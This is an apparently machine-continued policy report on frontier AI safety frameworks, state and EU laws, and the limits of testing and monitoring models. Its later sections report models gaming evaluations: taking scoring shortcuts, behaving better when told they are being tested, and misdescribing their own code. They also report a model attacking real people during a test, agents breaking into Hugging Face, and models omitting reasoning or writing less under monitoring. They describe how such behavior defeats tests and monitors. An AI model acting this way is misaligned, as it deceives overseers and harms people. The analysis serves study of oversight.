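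Testing of the model as an agent was also limited. Microsoft AI had trained it for long coding tasks with tools, but the internal testers did not examine its tool use. By August, when Microsoft opened the model to more customers, it warned in the catalog entry, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), that it had not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted content without human oversight or outside controls. It also said that customers who connect the model to tools are responsible for securing those tools. The warning is honest and useful, but it leaves the part of the assessment that Microsoft considers hardest to customers, who know less about the model.

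### Is naming a risk progress?

The first edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and autonomy but had no entry for loss of control. According to the change log in the 2026 edition, Microsoft added loss of control in an update that followed new laws in California and New York and an EU code of practice. Outside pressure seems to have led Microsoft to include the risk, but it has not yet produced a way to measure it.

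There is a good case that this is still progress, because a program cannot assign, fund or audit work on a risk its documents never mention. When Microsoft made loss of control a tracked capability, it brought the risk under its general commitment to model how each tracked risk could lead to harm and to use the results to guide testing. Microsoft must also discuss how to improve the framework at least once a year, and readers of the next edition can check whether the blank is still there.

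Leaving a threshold undefined may also be safer than setting a bad one. If Microsoft had invented a threshold for loss of control, its executives could approve a model that met it and mistakenly believe they had learned something about the risk. The company's history gives some reason for patience, since its Responsible AI Standard also began with open-ended considerations and gained concrete requirements after engineers had tried to use it.

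However, the new entry may not have changed anything yet. Microsoft writes that the 2026 changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". This could mean that the company was already working on loss of control before it said so, or that models released just after the revision went through the same checks as those released just before it. The definition also has a gap, because it describes a model that escapes control "when deployed", while Microsoft recognizes in its transparency report that the risk calls for safeguards during testing before deployment.

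In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a 37-page draft code of conduct intended to keep people in meaningful control of highly advanced AI, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The code is meant to guide model development from 2027 onward.

Naming the risk was a real but small step, and its value will depend on what Microsoft does next. The engineers in the 2019 pilot wanted requirements they could act on, and the executives who approve frontier models need the same. Microsoft could start by setting a deadline for the missing criteria and naming a person responsible for them. In the meantime, it could adopt provisional limits that do not depend on measuring a model's intentions, such as requiring a person to approve any irreversible action by a new model running inside the company, much as Copilot Cowork already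 needs approval before it sends an email.

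## Safety frameworks that companies write and the law enforces

The California and New York laws and the EU code of practice, which seem to have led Microsoft to name loss of control, expect a developer to write down how it will judge and reduce the most severe risks, and then to do what it wrote. They set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. This is management-based regulation, in which the law requires a firm to write and follow its own risk plan but doesn't prescribe the safeguards. Such a law doesn't go out of date each time a new model appears, but it lets each developer decide how strict its own obligations will be.

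### How promises became duties

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that lawmakers then built on these documents.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. The topics include capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and internal use,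 in which a developer runs a model inside the company before or without releasing it. Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The law now requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, and the state can fine it for failing to do so. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and the law gives the state no explicit power to reject a weak approach. A framework that leaves its thresholds for loss of control blank, as Microsoft's does, could arguably satisfy the law.

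New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies most of California's wording, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. New York is also creating an office to run the law, and the office can add reporting requirements. Both states require developers to report serious incidents. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

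The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The code goes further than the American laws in two ways. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories also agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They write their own criteria for "acceptable", but the European Commission's AI Office sees them and can question them.

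| Rule | What the developer writes and follows | What it publishes | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A framework on ten topics | The framework, and a risk summary for each new model | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A framework on the same topics, in detail | The same | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
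| EU code | A framework and a risk report for each model, both sent to the AI Office | Summaries, where these help to manage the risks | The European Commission, under the AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small because lawmakers reduced them. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York had planned $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's largest fine for one violation would be about 0.0012% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, a figure reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The European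 penalty is much larger. It could reach $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and the Commission has been able to impose it since August 2026.

### When management-based regulation works

Governments used this approach for food, chemicals and workplace safety long before AI. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer explain it by dividing a firm's work into planning, acting and producing results. A law can regulate a factory's actions by requiring a specific filter, its results by capping the pollution from its chimney, or its planning by requiring it to study its own processes and write a plan for polluting less.

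Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulating firms' planning makes sense when firms differ too much for one safeguard to suit them all and when the government cannot easily measure the results. In meat processing, for example, inspectors cannot test every cut for bacteria, so the law requires each plant to identify the points where contamination could occur and monitor them. Frontier AI also fits this description well, since no one can reliably measure how much risk remains in a released model. But a regulator that cannot measure the results will also find it hard to tell a good plan from a bad one.

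The best evidence that such laws can work comes from pollution regulation. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied 14 US states that required manufacturing plants to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. The laws generally did not require plants to carry out their plans. Bennear compared changes at plants subject to a planning law with changes at other plants, using data on just over 31,000 plants nationwide. The laws were associated with a drop of roughly 30 percent in the toxic chemicals that plants released. The effect faded after about six years.

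That is a large effect for a paperwork requirement. Planning probably made managers look for waste they had never examined, and they likely ran out of cheap improvements after a few years. However, plants reported their own releases, and states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution.

A plant manager could also check whether the plan was working by weighing the chemicals each year. AI developers have no comparable measure of deception in their models. But new models create new problems, so a yearly review could stay useful longer than it did in a factory that made the same product for decades.

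Planning can also be a formality. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, members of Congress noticed that BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which do not live there, among the wildlife to protect. BP had apparently reused material written for the Arctic, and the regulator had approved the plan.

Coglianese and Colton Crum apply the idea to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They prefer rules that work like a dog's leash, which lets the animal explore but keeps a person in control. Guardrails protect people only where the route is already known, and AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for that. Under leash-like rules, a company would have to look for the risks of its own systems, act on them and keep checking. Coglianese and Crum stress that these rules protect people only if regulators have the staff and skill to examine what companies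 are doing.

The obvious objection is that a company can loosen rules it writes for itself. SB 53 resembles the privacy certificates that one expert compared to a high jump in which the company sets its own bar. The law may even encourage low bars. If a company can be fined only for breaking what it wrote, its lawyers have good reason to replace specific promises with vague ones that nobody could prove it broke. Publication works against this, because customers, employees and journalists can compare one version with the next. Anthropic's framework has the longest history, so it is a good place to see which pressure is stronger.

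### How Anthropic's policy changed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards for models of a certain capability. GovAI describes that version's central commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. The table shows the main changes up to May 2026, based on Anthropic's (2026) version history.

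| Version | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Lengthens the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs and splits the one for AI research in two | Tighter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the threats that security must stop | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaces the promise to pause with public goals and regular risk reports | Replaced |
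| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and states that Anthropic remains free to pause | Clearer |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gives an oversight trust the power to approve outside reviewers and request reviews | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Redefined |

Some of the loosening was reasonable. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. It lengthened the interval between evaluations, arguing that this would prevent rushed testing. A compliance officer would welcome the disclosure, but an outsider would also notice that the company extended the deadline after missing it.

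The 2025 change about insiders is harder to defend. The old wording of the security standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with anyone a state had compromised. The narrower standard may have been a more honest account of what any company could achieve, but Anthropic adopted it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 and applying the standard for the first time.

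Version 3.0 was the biggest change, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current edition, explains the reasoning. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that pauses alone might only fall behind. In that case "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change.

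The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development if necessary when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise may never apply, because several developers are only months apart.

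In return, the public gets more information. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would pose similar risks anyway, the board and the oversight trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide.

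Anthropic also sets itself dated goals and reports whether it meets them. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal system that could get around its weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished the system in October, almost three months early. Goals like this are much easier to check than a promise to keep risk acceptable, but the company calls them "not hard commitments" and can change them.

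### A threshold crossed on a forecast

In November 2026 the new policy faced an important test. One of its capability thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A developer crosses this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of overall progress.

Anthropic illustrates "twice as fast" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computation and gets 3 times as much out of each unit, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

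The judgment was close, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In August, Anthropic reported a speedup of less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. In Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76 instead of 81. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by July 15, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

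The grey text in the accessibility example missed its threshold by a similar margin, but anyone could repeat the calculation that showed this. Here, the two organizations had to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI, a rate no one can observe.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not appear to cross the threshold by itself. Acting on a forecast is sensible because the research is already finished by the time its results are known. However, Zinner notes that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for readers to assess them.

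Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, the company could release a model that had crossed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. Now, when a model crosses the threshold, the company plans to take several measures that are useful but don't oblige it to stop. It will keep logs of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by employees or models. It will also fund ambitious security research and test its models' tendencies more systematically.

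Two weeks before it published version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. A critic could conclude that the company dropped a binding consequence just as it was about to apply. The timing doesn't settle whether the change was justified, though, because Anthropic's argument about competitors could be right regardless of when the company made it.

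SB 53 would not have prevented the change. It requires a company to publish and justify a revision, and Anthropic did both. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in compliance frameworks separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of which it published in December 2025. It can therefore weaken the policy, its best-known safety document, without changing the framework that California enforces. However, SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and this applies to statements about either document.

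### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which that person can reject. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. If a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds, an appropriate governance body within the company must accept the case for the model's safety before release. The framework does not name one responsible executive or describe how the board could overrule a decision to release. People inside Google may know these details, but an outsider could not tell from the framework whether the right person had signed off on a release.

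OpenAI's advisory group recommends changes to the framework and its leadership decides on them, as they do for model releases. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change to its requirements publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind plans to review its framework at least once a year. It presents its safeguards partly as recommendations to the whole industry, and these would protect society only if other developers adopted them too.

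In both companies, therefore, the people who can stop a release can also change the conditions for stopping one, whereas Microsoft's privacy lawyers cannot change the GDPR when a product fails to meet it.

### Do developers keep their word?

The most systematic check so far covers older and looser promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognize AI-generated content, and sixteen companies eventually signed. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), then searched for public evidence that each company had kept its promises.

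The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that the public had no way of knowing whether those 11 companies had kept their word. The companies may still have protected their weights, because the method counts only what they disclose, and they have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. High scores have the same limitation, since a company can disclose a great deal and still behave badly in ways it does not disclose.

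SB 53 made companies punishable for breaking the commitments in their safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against the company's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

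OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model could. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it.

The reply may be correct. It also shows how hard such a law is to enforce when a company writes the rule it has to obey, interprets it and can revise it after a dispute. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and lawmakers could apply the same principle to safety frameworks.

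In September, the Midas Project made another accusation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its newest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This is a better test of the law than the February dispute because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

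California sued OpenAI on November 16 under laws older than SB 53, after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the claims concern unfair competition and public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the competition law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake.

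The older laws also let the state seek more than fines, the only penalty in SB 53's own enforcement section. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the break-in.

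### A delay that no incident prompted

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. Alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

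If the account is accurate, the company did what a safety program should make possible. It acted before any harm occurred, and even before the model existed, and it gave up time in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders cannot easily confirm the account, though. One reader, commenting on the post, asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished training one set of models and planned to spend the time refining them anyway.

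SB 53, as it stands, could not have required the delay. Its ten topics include reviewing the risks before a developer releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but not before training starts. A developer could voluntarily add a review before training to its framework, and the state could then enforce it. Even so, a company in a close race might choose to pay a $1 million fine rather than wait six weeks.

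The EU code comes closer, because its signatories, including Anthropic, agree not to continue developing a model whose risks they find unacceptable. But Anthropic said it wanted to meet a higher standard, and did not say it had found the risks unacceptable. A rule enforces the standard in place at the time of the decision, whereas Anthropic's leaders delayed because they had decided that their standard was no longer good enough. They might not have raised it if doing so had also exposed them to fines for missing it.

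Amodei wants legislation to do part of this work. The proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a rule could have forced a delay in November if it had defined a sufficient improvement.

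Lawmakers could already write such a rule for security, forbidding a developer to begin a large training run until government testers had tried and failed to steal the weights of its current model. To write one for alignment, they would first need a test that a model could not pass simply by recognizing that it was being tested and behaving well until the test ended.

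## Testing models that may know they are being tested

Such a test is hard to design because an evaluation only samples a model's behavior. An evaluator tests the model in perhaps a few thousand situations and infers how it will behave in the millions it will meet after release. A web page's color contrast, however, is the same whether or not anyone is checking it, and an access log records events that have already happened.

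An auditor who checks a random sample of former employees' accounts can draw conclusions about the rest, because the unchecked accounts should be similar. But nobody can randomly sample a model's future interactions, so testers have to invent situations, and the model can respond to anything in them, including clues that they are invented. If those clues change its behavior, running more tests of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested.

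### How often models suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

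*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Models like this one write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and evaluators read it for signs of trouble. The article also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon stated outright that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

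Anthropic has its own measurements. It released the model on November 9 in two versions, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone may use it, while Mythos is for approved organizations.

For the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, Anthropic had an investigator examine each test transcript using interpretability tools, which are techniques for reading a model's internal activity. A judge then scored test awareness from 1 to 10, with a score of 6 or more meaning that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that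 level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts. The figures of 29, 43 and 96 percent can't be read as a trend, because the 43 percent leaves out cases in which the model suspected a test and did nothing about it, and AISI used different tests from Anthropic's. Only the four scores from 32 to 43 percent are on the same scale, and they show a moderate rise.

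A model can also suspect a test, even 96 percent of the time, without behaving deceptively. Anthropic's written principles for Claude, for example, allow it to point out that a situation looks like a test and advise it to "behave as if the consequences may be real".

AISI's figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which the model suspects a test during ordinary use. If the two rates were the same, the model's suspicion would not help it tell when it could safely misbehave. It would be worrying if the model often suspected a test while being tested but rarely did so during real work.

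### What the suspicion changes

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the behavior of Mythos 5.2, in either direction or size. The 43 percent shows that awareness often influenced a choice. The choice could have been to take more care, to mention the test or to conceal something, and each of these should affect a reader's confidence differently.

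An experimenter can measure the effect by changing what a model believes about its situation while keeping everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simple version. The task included a tempting way to get a good score without properly doing the work. In some runs, the instructions began with an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

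| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model behaved much the same whether or not the prompt included a line saying that someone was measuring its behavior, while the newer one took about four-fifths fewer shortcuts with the line included. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative. The line may also have hinted at what the task's author wanted, in which case the model was following instructions better rather than hiding anything. Either way, a developer that tested Fable 5.2 only with the line included would have badly underestimated how often it takes shortcuts without it.

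On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 at first looked almost perfectly honest. An automated grader had flagged some of its work, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice suspected the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences mattered. An auditor who accepts management's description of a control without testing the control could make the same mistake.

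### How much a passed test is worth

A worked example shows why the effect on behavior matters. The inputs are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a new model has an unnoticed dangerous tendency, the test exposes such a tendency 90 percent of the time, and a safe model always passes.

Suppose that of 1,000 models like this one, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test exposes 45 of the dangerous ones. The other 5 pass, along with all 950 safe models, so a model that passes has a 5 / 955 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.5 percent. That is almost ten times lower than the 5 percent chance before the test.

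Now suppose that a dangerous model recognizes the test 96 percent of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The 96 percent is AISI's figure, but this assumption goes far beyond AISI's finding, which was only that the model considered the possibility that it was being tested. Of the 50 dangerous models, 48 recognize the test and pass. The test works normally on the other 2 and exposes 1.8 of them on average. That leaves 48.2 dangerous models among the 998.2 that pass, or about 4.8 percent. The developer learns almost nothing from a pass, because the share was already 5 percent before the test.

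The general formula is:

chance that a dangerous model passes = h + (1 − h) × (1 − d)

Here d is the share of dangerous models that the test exposes when they don't recognize it, and h is the share of tests in which a dangerous model behaves well because it recognizes the test. In the first case h is 0, and in the second it is 0.96. If the model recognized the test just as often but changed its behavior only half of those times, h would be 0.48 and a pass would lower the risk to about 2.7 percent. The value of a pass depends heavily on h, which can't be determined just by counting how often a model suspects it is being tested.

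Repeating the test can help a great deal, but only if each run gives the model a separate chance of missing the clues that it is being tested. Suppose the evaluator runs the test 100 times and a dangerous model has a fresh 4 percent chance of missing the clues each time. It would get through all 100 runs only about 2.6 percent of the time, so a clean record would lower the risk that the model is dangerous to roughly 0.13 percent. If the same clue gives away every run, however, repeating the test adds almost nothing. An auditor should therefore check how much the test situations differed before relying on the number of runs.

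If a model recognizes that it is being tested, that mainly weakens the evidence from a pass. But a developer might also want to dismiss a failure if the model's reasoning shows that it thought nothing was real, much as a company might excuse an employee who ignored a fire alarm because she thought it was a drill.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends, with good reason, that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The researchers recreated in simulation an evaluation in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had no part in the task. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly,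 it said that attacking would harm real people.

### How a penalty could spoil the evidence

A model's written reasoning is often the easiest way to find out how it interprets a test, but a developer can ruin this evidence by accident. Suppose the developer tries to discourage shortcuts by penalizing the model during training whenever its reasoning mentions one. The model could learn to stop taking shortcuts, or only to stop mentioning them.

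Either way, a reviewer who counted the shortcuts discussed in the model's reasoning would see the number fall. If the model had only stopped mentioning them, the reasoning would look better but be a less accurate record, and the reviewer could find this out only by checking the work itself.

Compliance officers face this problem with employees. If the photo-sharing company had disciplined the engineer who reported that a backup system was keeping deleted locations, its next quarterly report would probably have listed fewer incidents. This is why good programs protect people who report problems. A developer can take a similar precaution by never penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

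An ordinary compliance program could enforce that policy well. A company could require a sign-off before anyone changes the training penalties and run an automatic check that none of them applies to the reasoning. An auditor could then inspect the records of both without having to know what the model intends.

A model's written reasoning can also become less useful to a monitor without any mistake in training, because a model that can solve more without writing down the steps leaves less to read. AISI tested how hard a math problem models could solve this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that AISI estimates would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while earlier models had reached only about 6 minutes, 凤凰网 reports.

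AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being instructed to. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored, and Google has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors.

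### Can behavioral tests support what the laws ask for?

In their May position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the problem is more fundamental than a flaw in any particular test. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments, including California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. In their reading, these increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe. The available evidence comes mostly from evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior.

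Their central argument is that a model that hides a tendency throughout an evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so nobody can tell the two apart by analyzing that record. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

They still see uses for behavioral tests. A test can show that a model has an ability, because the evaluator can watch the model use it. It can also put bounds on specific problems such as demographic bias. In their view, tests fail when someone uses them to prove that deception or a hidden objective is absent.

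They then compare the access each instrument's evidence would require with the access independent evaluators usually get, and call the difference the "audit gap". Singapore's testing scheme does best, because many of its claims are narrow enough to check from outside. SB 53 does worst of the main cases, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk would take access outside evaluators do not normally have.

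SB 53 does not literally require such proof, since a developer only has to publish and follow its own approach. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish satisfying a law from verifying a claim, and focus on verification. Their criticism is therefore more about what a reader can conclude from a compliant document than about whether developers are breaking the law.

The argument also assumes that the model hides its tendency every time. As the calculation with 100 runs shows, a model that occasionally misses the clues will, over enough varied tests, produce different results from a model without the tendency. Tests can therefore provide evidence, though not proof, that a tendency is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on facts about the model that developers have barely begun to measure. This conclusion is weaker than the paper's title, but it should still concern a company preparing to release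 a model.

Publishing more about the tests would not solve this. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six cases of AI governance. The first is a statistical tool that some US courts use in sentencing. Its developer keeps the method secret, but any trained statistician could assess it if a court forced disclosure. Facebook's redacted privacy assessments had a similar remedy. Rost argues that when a system behaves differently because someone is evaluating it, disclosure no longer restores oversight, even if it includes full access to the system's weights and training logs. Rost was the only person who rated the six cases, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

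Seth and Sankarapu are more hopeful about access. They want laws to limit reliance on behavioral evidence, and they want outside evaluators to be able to examine a model's internal activity before release. Which view is right depends largely on how well anyone can interpret that activity.

### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, its network produces long lists of numbers. A linear probe is a formula that turns one of these lists into a single score:

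score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the model's internal numbers. Researchers choose the weights (the w's) and the constant b using examples they already know to be honest or deceptive, so that the deceptive ones score high. They then apply the formula to new responses.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even a detector this accurate would raise mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive and the probe catches 97 percent of them. In 100,000 responses, it would flag 97 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be genuine. Somebody would have to investigate the false alarms too, as the State Department's staff did with an email alert that had raised false alarms before.

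Probes also depend on examples in which researchers know that a model was deceptive. A probe that works well on these examples might miss deception that nobody arranged, because the two may differ.

Other results suggest that a model's internals can reveal things its behavior doesn't show. In one study the paper cites, a model's internal inclination to refuse a request fell sharply just before it answered, which nobody could have seen from the answer alone. In a blind exercise, teams with interpretability tools and access to a model's data did much better at finding its hidden objective than a team without access to the data. The exercise doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the data, but both require access that outside auditors rarely have.

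But interpretability is still a young field. Seth and Sankarapu describe Google DeepMind as shifting from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks to more practical methods, though they treat Anthropic as an exception. Developers are starting to use simple techniques such as linear probes in some live systems, but more advanced ones are still experimental and not ready for broad use where safety depends on them.

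For now, an auditor should use these tools to supplement behavioral tests. If a probe and a behavioral test disagree, the developer has something specific to investigate before release. If they agree, the developer's confidence should rise somewhat, but a clean probe reading should not outweigh a bad test result. The same caution applies to the 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2, since Anthropic obtained it with interpretability tools.

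Seth and Sankarapu propose two further kinds of evidence for outside evaluators. One comes from altering part of a model's internal activity to see whether its behavior changes, which helps show whether that activity matters. The other comes from comparing a model before and after a stage of training. They concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself.

### Watching the model at work

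A developer can also collect evidence after release, when the tasks are real. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. The monitor can block an action or refer it to a person.

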